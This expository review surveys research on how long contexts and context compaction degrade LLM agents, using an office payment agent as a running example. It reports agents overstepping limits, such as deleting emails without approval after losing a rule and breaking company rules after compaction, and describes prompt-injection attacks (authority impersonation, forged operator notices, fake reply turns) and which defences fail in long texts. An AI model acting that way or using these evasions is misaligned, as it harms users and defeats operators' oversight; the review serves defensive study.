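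This test increases the distance between evidence and question along with the length. In another test, the researchers kept the evidence and question together at the end of the text and put blank space before them. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, but the models could attend to the blanks, so some dilution was possible. Neither test rules out both distance and dilution, though together they show that neither factor alone explains the whole loss.

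Shortening the text restored much of Mistral's lost accuracy. On school maths problems of 26,250 tokens, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from a new, short prompt.

The performance of larger commercial models of the time declined much less. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of the four tasks and nothing on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 did slightly better on the maths problems with the blanks than without. The large effects of length alone therefore come mainly from small open models that are now about two years old.

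Realistic text is harder to ignore than blanks. Bansal and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters a log of bank transactions with one error and program code with one bug. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding text grew, even though the error stayed the same. Letting the models reason before answering helped with short texts but hardly at all with long ones.

Bansal and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic. A reasoning token's attention to the evidence limits how much of that evidence it can carry, so further reasoning doesn't help if every token misses the evidence. But the added transactions and code resembled the material the models had to find, so the experiment increased distractors as well as length.

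### Long searches by current agents

Newer models still have trouble in long sessions, but often of a different kind. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5, on questions that require many web or document searches. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and could take up to 100 turns. A judge model sorted the runs by how they ended, and its labels matched human experts' labels in 98.7% of the 300 runs checked.

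As runs grew longer, the agents increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting they were unsure, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard web questions, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways. For the office agent, ending a search with "I couldn't confirm the account" is much less dangerous than confidently making a wrong payment, but the invoice still goes unpaid.

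Xia and colleagues offer some evidence that question difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and failure, although hard questions do lead to long searches. These endings were common among the failed runs even on questions that the same model answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts.

The researchers also labelled each step as struggling if the agent repeated failed attempts or made no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps were more likely to end inconclusively. Among runs with a similar share of struggling steps, longer runs were generally more likely to end that way. Both the agent's own record of failure and the length of the run thus seem to make an inconclusive ending more likely, although this comparison can't rule out other differences between the questions.

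Telling the agent to continue after it had given up lowered the rate of inconclusive endings by at most 0.4 percentage points. Removing old text from the context helped far more, but it made searches longer and often left them unfinished.

Xia and colleagues left out closed models because their developers usually hide the reasoning that the labels depend on. The results therefore don't show how often the strongest commercial agents give up.

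### Step count or length

A long task can fail even if the agent reads perfectly. If each of H steps succeeds with probability r, and one error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

P(success) = r^H

At 99% per step, the chance of getting through 196 steps is only 14%.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) argues that this compounding, rather than context length, makes agents' performance decline. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In three of its four tasks, the agent applied a sequence of 2 to 32 operations, for example to a set of account balances. Mittal ran the same sequences in three versions and measured how much the odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled.

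| Version | How the agent receives the operations | Fall in the odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | 36% |
| Compressed | One per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over state | 50% |
| Padded | All in a single turn | 33% |

Mittal reports these as log-odds slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40. The natural version did best at every number of operations. The difference between the natural and padded slopes could be due to chance, which suggests that spreading the work over many turns isn't the problem. Since a shorter context made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline.

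The experiment counts against the idea that agents always do better with less text. But it can't show that length is harmless, because no version adds irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations fixed. The padded version contains no filler, despite its name. The compressed version removes some of the agent's own earlier work, which Mittal acknowledges is a different problem from failing to find a fact in a long document.

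In the fourth task, the agent followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with 2 links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The simple formula fits only loosely, since it assumes a constant r, while accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal's projection of 42% success on 8-step benchmarks also doesn't follow from the formula, since the stated average of r = 0.61 gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

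A shorter context can also help an agent through a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns. The older turns included its own mistakes, which made further mistakes more likely. The task had no long-range dependencies, so the model didn't need the removed turns. Mittal's compressed version may have left out some useful text, which would explain why the two results were opposite.

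A long chain of steps also does not always end in collapse. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint. This took 196 dependent tool calls, and the model had to copy four large numbers exactly from one call to the next.

With the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, some because the researchers had aborted them during development. The success rate across all runs was 20%, which still implies a reliability of about 99.2% per call. The model succeeded only when its reasoning from earlier turns stayed in its context, so a longer context was better here.

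Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, more directly separated the effect of missing information from the effect of length. They gave four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, tasks in which a step needed an earlier result that was no longer in the context. With nothing added, the models got 11.3% of these steps right. Restoring the result raised this to 100%, while adding irrelevant text of the same length instead lowered it to 0%.

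One missing result can cause errors in many later steps. In one run of 64 sums, 19 errors came from missing inputs and 26 more from correct arithmetic on numbers that were already wrong. The models tested are the newest closed models in this line of research, although stronger ones have since appeared. Their failures came from lost information, and the tests don't measure how well they perform on a very long text that still contains everything.

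The same study includes 3,592 runs of OpenHands, a coding agent. For each run, it reports peak memory demand, an estimate of how much earlier information the agent still needs at one time. Runs with higher peak demand failed more often, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Mehrotra and colleagues adjusted for run length and task difficulty. After that adjustment, each doubling of demand multiplied the odds of failure by 1.016 (95% confidence interval 0.992 to 1.041). This result is not evidence that long contexts are safe, because peak demand doesn't measure how much text is in the context and the adjustment removes the effect of run length.

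A separate analysis of 4,987 coding runs hints at an effect of distance. Agents reread a relevant file less often the further back it was, and this decline was about 5% steeper per doubling of distance in failed runs than in successful ones.

### Refusals that rise and fall

Long contexts also affect whether an agent refuses harmful requests. Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks such as fraud, each with a harmless counterpart. They took the easiest versions, which include step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task.

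GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without the added text and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed consistently high. DeepSeek-V3.1's changed little until the text approached the limit of its context window, then rose sharply.

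These shifts are hard to interpret as changes in safety alone because both agents also struggled with harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so some of its new refusals may reflect confusion, and Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training triggered them all. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less often but scored zero on the harmless tasks, so it could hardly have completed a harmful one either.

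A few refusals also came after the agent had started using its tools, when it may already have gathered information or changed something. All four models date from 2025. Random tokens are an extreme kind of filler, and ordinary prose did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano.

### Prohibitions that fade

An agent's other rules, such as the office agent's telephone rule, come from its operator. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models to test how well such rules last. In each trial, an agent investigated a computer fault and, at its second turn, read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report, and software checked the report against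 the rules.

In the headline result, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included the incident number. Results across the full set of rules were more mixed.

| Mistral Large 3: reports that obey the rule (%) | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Required: opening label | 100 | 100 | 100 |
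| Required: closing tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Prohibited: bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| Prohibited: code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| Prohibited: headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Prohibited: first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Prohibited: the word "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Compliance with one prohibition fell sharply, compliance with another fell to about half, and the other three mostly held. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only three other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron's results went up and down. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, so fading is not inevitable in recent models. The pattern "prohibitions fade, requirements hold" therefore applies to some rules in some models.

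Gamage's main explanation is dilution, in which the policy at turn 2 gets less attention as text accumulates. Another possibility is that the agent imitates its own earlier replies. Every reply with an incident number or a forbidden bullet point gives it an example to copy, while a reply that avoids bullet points gives it a less visible one. Gamage accepts that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

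Gamage gave the agents descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. This raised the share of reports that broke at least one rule by an average of 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. As a control, Gamage also gave those two models 20 descriptions of neutral monitoring tools, similar in structure and slightly longer. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Gamage attributes the rest to the content of the cloud descriptions, which fits the evidence that distractors do more harm than filler.

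The control did not include Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, the models that broke the bullet-point rule most often. In Mistral, the extra tools lowered compliance with that rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5. They made no consistent difference from turn 10 onwards, and at turn 16 compliance was 43% with them and 33% without. If the volume of text were diluting the rule, another 10,000 tokens should have lowered compliance at those later turns too. Self-imitation seems at least as likely an explanation for this model.

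None of the experiment's three arms repeats the rules, so the claim in the paper's abstract that repeating them restores compliance is untested. Gamage suggests repeating them before a model reaches its "safe turn depth", the point at which compliance falls below 50%. For the bullet-point rule, that is turn 10.6 for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen. This threshold is far too late for a rule that protects payments, because the agent would already be disobeying it half the time.

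Ma and Liu (2025) report a more favourable result in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules, followed by up to 200 turns, each containing 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. The models retained the facts and rules far better than the researchers expected. The design may have helped, because at every turn the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on those facts, so it kept restating them.

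The office agent's telephone rule is a requirement, but it applies only when a supplier's account has changed, so after sixty invoices the context may not contain a single example of the agent following it. Gamage's requirements applied to every reply, so continued compliance with them is weak evidence that an agent would still make the call.

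## What is lost when context is summarised or discarded

In Gamage's trials, agents obeyed some rules less and less even though the rules stayed in the context. Compaction, in which the software around the model shortens the text to fit the context window, can remove a rule altogether.

### Trigger, summary and fresh context

Compaction starts when the text passes a set share of the window:

ℓ(Hₜ) ≥ α · L

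Here ℓ(Hₜ) is the length in tokens of the history up to turn t, L is the size of the window, and α is the share of the window at which compaction starts. With a window of 200,000 tokens and α at 0.9, compaction starts at 180,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at 90% to 95%, although some developers compact much earlier to save money.

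The software then prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. The prompt in that study lists what the summary should include: what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, and any user requests or constraints that should persist. Some systems delete text instead, keeping only the latest messages or replacing old tool results with a short placeholder.

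Finally, the software opens a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The next compaction works from this text, so a detail missing from the first summary will also be missing from the second, unless the agent comes across it again in between.

The harm an omission does depends on whether the information exists elsewhere and whether anything prompts the agent to look for it. If the summary omits the printer's account number, the payment form still has an empty field for it, and the agent can open the supplier page again. But if the summary omits an instruction the clerk typed that morning to pay nothing over €5,000 without confirmation, the agent has no file to recover it from and no empty field to prompt a question. A written rule is only slightly safer. The telephone rule is in the payments policy, but an agent whose context no longer mentions the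 rule has no particular reason to open the policy.

### An inbox after compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had lost one of her instructions. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

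Fortune (2026) covered the case in March, after speakers had debated it on the main stage at the Mobile World Congress. One speaker said that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The diagnosis is Yue's own. She had removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

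Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. In each of 100 sessions, the user asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act without approval. The software compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message such as "continue", which did not approve any deletions, then restarted the agent.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but deleted some afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were ones where the rule had been lost. The agent therefore deleted emails in about 37% of the sessions without the rule and 8% of those with it.

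When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions, so the missing rule explains only part of the problem. In one published session, the task had also changed in the summary, from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. The agent received the "continue" message only after compaction, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have responded with its full history.

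### Governance Decay

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compares how agents handle the same final request with and without compaction. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows, and the final request is for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software then checks whether the agent's tool call has the forbidden effect. The main experiment covers seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions, with three repeats each, or 1,323 episodes in total.

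| Violations (%) | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rule. Chen suggests that the summary drops the rule while making the pending task look normal. But each model had only 27 runs per condition, and DeepSeek had 16 violations after compaction against 10 when it was never given the rule, a gap that could be due to chance.

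The violations depended on whether the rule remained in the shortened context. A judge model examined 405 shortened contexts from five of the models, including some contexts from tests with an attacker. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 contexts that still contained it and broke it in 38% of the 315 that didn't.

In a further test with GLM-5.1, Chen edited the summaries by hand. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. It also never broke the rule when given the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. The missing rule therefore caused the violations in this test, but 5,900 tokens is too short to show how the agent would behave with a very long context.

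Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit or a required language, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse many harmful requests, so they may refuse even when the written rule is gone. The office agent's telephone rule is a company rule. Paying an invoice is an ordinary, helpful act, and a model can't learn from training that this company wants a phone call first.

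### Which model writes the summary

One model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen paired three summarisers with three agents on the five company-rule tasks to find out whether the summariser or the agent caused the violations.

| Violations (%) | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| Summary by GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
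| Summary by Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM-5.1 had looked immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. All three agents mostly obeyed the rule when they worked from GLM's summaries. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser rather than the agent is too strong, because the agents' violation rates ranged from 33% to 93% with the same DeepSeek summaries. Each pairing of agent and summariser has only 15 runs, but the effect of GLM's summaries is large enough to be clear even in so small a sample.

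The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule appears in the context. Chen placed the same rules in four parts of the context and found that compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 points when it was a memory entry and 33 points when a tool had returned it. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system message, because the software copies that message unchanged and summarises only the rest. When turns were deleted instead of summarised, keeping the oldest turn along with the latest ones produced no violations, whereas keeping only the latest turns produced a violation rate of 38%.

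Chen's setup made rules more likely to be lost by forcing summaries to be very short. As the limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Ready-made software also lost rules. With the summariser from LangMem, a published memory library, agents broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs on DeepSeek and 14 of 20 on GLM-5.1. Chen also found that an attacker who controls some of the text an agent reads can make the loss of a rule more likely.

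An agent that has lost a rule doesn't necessarily break it. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) recorded 90 runs with five models. The software had removed or damaged the rule in 20 of them, but no agent proposed a forbidden action in any run. The requests in these runs were neutral, and the tool descriptions still contained hints of the policy. In Chen's tests, the final request asked for the forbidden act itself. The 30% rate therefore applies to agents asked to do something forbidden, and it probably overstates how often they would do it unasked. Yue's agent falls between these two cases, since its job was to choose emails for deletion.

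### Good scores, missing rules

Salle and colleagues studied both performance and rules in much longer tasks. Their agents reproduced research papers (PaperBench), rebuilt existing programs from scratch (ProgramBench) and trained small language models (PostTrainBench). The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its context 15 times per run on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times.

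Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Its score on ProgramBench hardly changed. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion, and the study has only two runs per task and setting.

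Scores probably held steady because these tasks set a fixed goal and leave the work on disk. An agent that has lost the details of its program can reread the code, but it can't reread the rules. ProgramBench's first message prohibits copying the original program or using the internet, and requires an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for lasting constraints.

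Models differed widely in how many rules their summaries omitted, from an average of 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models also compacted far more often than Opus, so they produced most of the later summaries. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 omitted rules may therefore come from the mix of models rather than from accumulating loss. The study also doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

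Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. An agent can see from the finished code which features it has built, but it can seldom tell which files the user wanted left alone.

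Repeated compaction makes such losses worse. If each summary keeps a limit with probability 0.63, and the losses are independent, the chance that the limit survives three summaries is

0.63³ = 0.25

Real losses are probably slower, because a rule prominent enough to survive one summary is more likely to survive the next.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with compaction methods keeping only 17% of constraints on average. Their design explains some of this. They placed most constraints in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, and the chat histories each joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as finished. But joining can't explain all of the loss, because the research histories were single continuous sessions, and in one comparison their summaries kept only 5.4% of constraints.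 Wang and colleagues also mostly used small open models, while the sessions in the coding study came from a commercial product, Claude Code. GPT-5.4 mini, the only proprietary model they tested, kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints depending on the setting.

Users can slightly improve the chance that a constraint survives summarisation. One summariser kept 9.1% of constraints with plain wording and 22.0% when the user called the constraint important. Constraints also tended to survive more often when they came late in the history, and in one set of histories about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens. Compacting earlier might therefore make each summary more likely to keep a constraint, but it also means more summaries and so more chances to lose it. The study didn't test which effect is larger over a whole session.

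### Pinning and replaying rules

The most direct fix is constraint pinning, in which the software stores each rule separately and copies it word for word into the context after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models Chen tested and added about 47 tokens each time. It also didn't make agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only part of the history.

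A person or model must recognise a constraint before it can be pinned. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any constraint to a list, which the software then attaches to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, and processing 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds. Because the model reads only user messages, it would miss a telephone rule that the agent had found in the payments policy. A rule that nobody states outright is even harder to pin, because the software has no sentence to copy.

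Agents can also disobey a rule that the software has preserved. With the list attached, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, but the researchers measured it with questions that had two possible answers, one of which obeyed the rule. Choosing the right answer is easier than holding back in the middle of a task, and the 13 inbox sessions that had deletions despite a restated rule are less reassuring. A pinned rule can also lose its effect as the text after it grows, as some of Gamage's rules did.

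An agent may also believe that someone has cancelled a pinned rule. Chen tested this with a false notice in the operator's name, placed in the recent part of the context where compaction wouldn't touch it. Violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that only the operator could change lowered this to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules outside the text the model reads, because the model can't reliably tell a real notice from a forged one there.

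A company with hundreds of rules may not have room to pin them all. Policy replay stores the rules in a register outside the conversation. Before the agent acts, software selects the rules that could apply to the available tools and copies those into the context in full. When the office agent is about to pay an invoice, the software would include the telephone rule and leave out the rules on holiday requests.

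Even the applicable rules may not fit in the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro compared several designs on 48 cases meant to strain that space. Ordinary replay and ordinary pinning each called the model with some of the rules missing in 25 cases. With an added check that all the rules fit, the software stopped in those 25 cases instead, so the model never ran with rules missing. The office agent would then leave an invoice unpaid until someone intervened, which is usually cheaper than paying the wrong account.

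These counts show which rules reach the model, not what it does with them. The same limit applies to Santos-Grueiro's test of where to keep a rule, which replayed recorded agent sessions under increasing pressure on space:

ρ = tokens competing for space / tokens of space available

A widely used context manager from Microsoft's AutoGen framework retained every rule placed in a protected system message, even at ρ = 3. It retained only 15% of the rules placed in ordinary history at ρ = 0.5, and none at ρ = 0.75 or above. The recorded sessions never exceeded ρ = 0.113, so the experiment shows how the software behaves when space runs short, but not how often that happens.

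### Recovering what compaction removed

An agent needs more from its past than rules. Mehta and Datta (2026) asked in *Plans Fade Fast* whether preserving the agent's plan is enough. Their agent, running on the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B, did chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. A typical task is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. The agent wrote a plan early on, and the researchers compared four ways of handling the history, with 150 runs each.

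| History the agent keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| System prompt and four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan protected | 20.7% |
| The same, with occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Protecting the plan recovered none of the lost performance. The shortened histories also lacked earlier observations and actions. An agent needs these to know, for example, which cupboards it has already searched. The small differences among the three shortened versions mean little, because the amount of text differed between versions and the researchers no longer have the individual task results they would need to calculate how uncertain these rates are. However, the gap between the shortened versions and the full history is large.

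The office agent would have the same difficulty. Even with the rule about when to phone a supplier pinned, it still needs to know which suppliers it has already called and what they said. Nobody can list all such details in advance, which is the argument for storing removed text where the agent can retrieve it.

*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) introduces VISTA, a system that divides the context into numbered blocks and shows the agent a dashboard with each block's size, age and status, along with the space left. The agent can archive a block, which moves the exact text to a file and leaves a short summary and the file's location in the context. It can later read back all or part of the file. If the context exceeds its limit, VISTA disables the ordinary tools until the agent frees some space.

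The dashboard supplies information that models are bad at estimating. When the researchers asked four models for the total size of their own context, the typical error was between 43% and 84%. When the models could see the dashboard, the typical error fell to zero.

The main test used LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks, such as sorting email, in which surplus material can be added without changing the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the tasks with VISTA and with a plain agent loop that cuts old text when space runs out. At the 8,000-token setting, VISTA completed 86.7% of tasks and the plain loop 84.0%, a difference of two tasks. At 128,000 tokens, VISTA completed 50.7% and the plain loop 22.7%, or 38 tasks against 17. VISTA also cost less at that setting, $0.93 per task compared with $1.26. Between the two settings, VISTA's success rate fell by 36 points and the plain loop's by 61.

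Much of the benefit on this benchmark seems to come from choosing well what to remove, and less than one might expect comes from storage alone. Without the dashboard, the agent could still archive and recover text, but it completed only 28 tasks. It archived blocks 255 times and read them back 57 times, while the full version archived 69 times and read back 105 times. With the dashboard but no way to recover archived text, the agent completed 34 tasks, and the four-task difference from the full version could be chance.

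Salle and colleagues tried a simpler archive, in which the software saved the full history to a file before each compaction and the summary included the file's location. This didn't improve scores on any of their benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Their agents already had most of their work on disk, so a second copy of the history was less useful than in LOCA-Bench, where much of the evidence arrives as tool results.

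Neither experiment tested whether an agent can recover a lost rule from an archive. The agent would have to look for the rule before acting, and a summary that omits the telephone rule gives it no reason to search. An archive is better suited to account numbers and call records, because the agent is likely to notice they are missing when it needs them.

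## Injected instructions inside long contexts

A long context can weaken the office agent's telephone rule. It might also weaken an attacker's instruction, such as hidden text in an invoice that tells the agent to forward the printer's correspondence, because those few dozen tokens compete with everything else in the context. But length could also help the attacker by hiding the instruction from a detector or by weakening whatever stops the agent from obeying it. In experiments so far, longer contexts changed the success of attacks on undefended agents fairly little, but made several defences much less effective.

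### Length with and without a defence

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in four tasks where a model reads one long document: reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker wants a high rating for the paper, a "qualified" verdict for the candidate, approval for the code, or a link in the email summary.

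The most effective handwritten attack impersonates an authority, such as the conference's organisers. Without a defence, it succeeded on 70% to 100% of the synthetic documents in each task with Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark's default model. The much newer GPT-5.6 produced the attacker's result 61% of the time on average with the attack, and 8% of the time without any injection. The planted text also makes false claims, for example that the paper has won awards, so part of the attack's success may come from this false evidence rather than from the injected instructions.

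Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of length by keeping the paper and the attack fixed and varying how much of the paper the model read. The table compares results with no defence, with PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove injected text, and with Meta-SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in documents.

| Attack success (%) | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
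|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92 | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract and two sections | 93 | 19 | 2 |
| Full paper | 98 | 45 | 78 |

The last row may contain a mistake, because its figures match the averages over all four tasks given elsewhere in the study. For paper review alone, the study reports 100%, 56% and 100%, which would make the decline of both defences steeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether dilution or position causes the decline.

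Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, compared short and long versions of the same questions. They started from Inj-SQuAD, a set of short passages with planted instructions that comes from *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025). They used a language model to expand the text before and after the sentence containing the answer. This worked for 694 of 900 samples and produced contexts averaging 4,032 words. The table gives attack success averaged over five attack styles.

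| Attack success (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: short | Long | Llama 3.1 70B: short | Long | Qwen3 30B: short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.2 | 87.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the data | 89.8 | 85.5 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Warning about malicious content | 85.9 | 87.5 | 51.1 | 80.4 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Spotlight: markers around the data | 74.4 | 61.8 | 56.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 | 52.2 |
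| Sandwich: user's request repeated after the data | 61.6 | 52.2 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 27.7 |
| RAGDefender: filter that compares passages | 83.1 | 87.0 | 52.3 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 66.1 |
| MELON: second run with the user's task hidden | 45.7 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| Trained detector that removes injections | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MINE | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

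On Llama 3.1 70B, the reminder, the warning and RAGDefender became much less effective in long contexts. Phan and colleagues say longer text dilutes the reminder and the warning. But on the other two models, the effectiveness of these defences changed by less than 6 points, sometimes for the better. They gave those models little protection even in short contexts, so their effectiveness could not fall much.

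Repeating the user's request after the data worked slightly better on average in long contexts for all three models, perhaps because the repeated request comes right before the answer. The effect varied by attack, though. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate of a plain command against this defence fell from 15.6% to 4.5% in long contexts, while the rate for text imitating a finished reply and a new user turn rose from 16.0% to 32.9%.

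A defence can also stop attacks by discarding the evidence. The trained detector blocked every injection, but the models then answered only 63% to 72% of the long questions correctly, compared with 81% to 89% under MINE. With MELON, they answered at most 23% correctly.

Evidence on agents is thinner. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that handle email, code repositories and Slack messages, and tuned the attack separately with and without 8,000 tokens of filler. On average over four models, a complete instruction succeeded 29.3% of the time without filler and 25.3% with it. The rate fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.1 but rose from 10% to 19% for Qwen 3.6 27B, so filler may hide an instruction from some agents but not others. Agents can also piece together and follow an instruction split across several sources.

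### Position in the text and in the run

Liu and colleagues also moved the injection within the document.

| Attack success (%) | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Résumé screening | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email summary | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Code review | 53 | 85 | 87 |

Position made a large difference only in code review. With 100 documents per task, the margin of error can reach almost 10 points either way, so the differences for email could be chance. The attack on résumés always succeeded, which left no room for an effect of position.

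Two studies of agents also found that injected instructions work better late in a tool's result. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a test set of agent tasks, injections worked best at the very end of the result. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that they succeeded more often in the later fields of a result, but also when the agent encountered them earlier in its run. These findings are compatible because text at the end of the latest result is close to the agent's next output, and an instruction that arrives early in the run leaves the agent more time to act on it.

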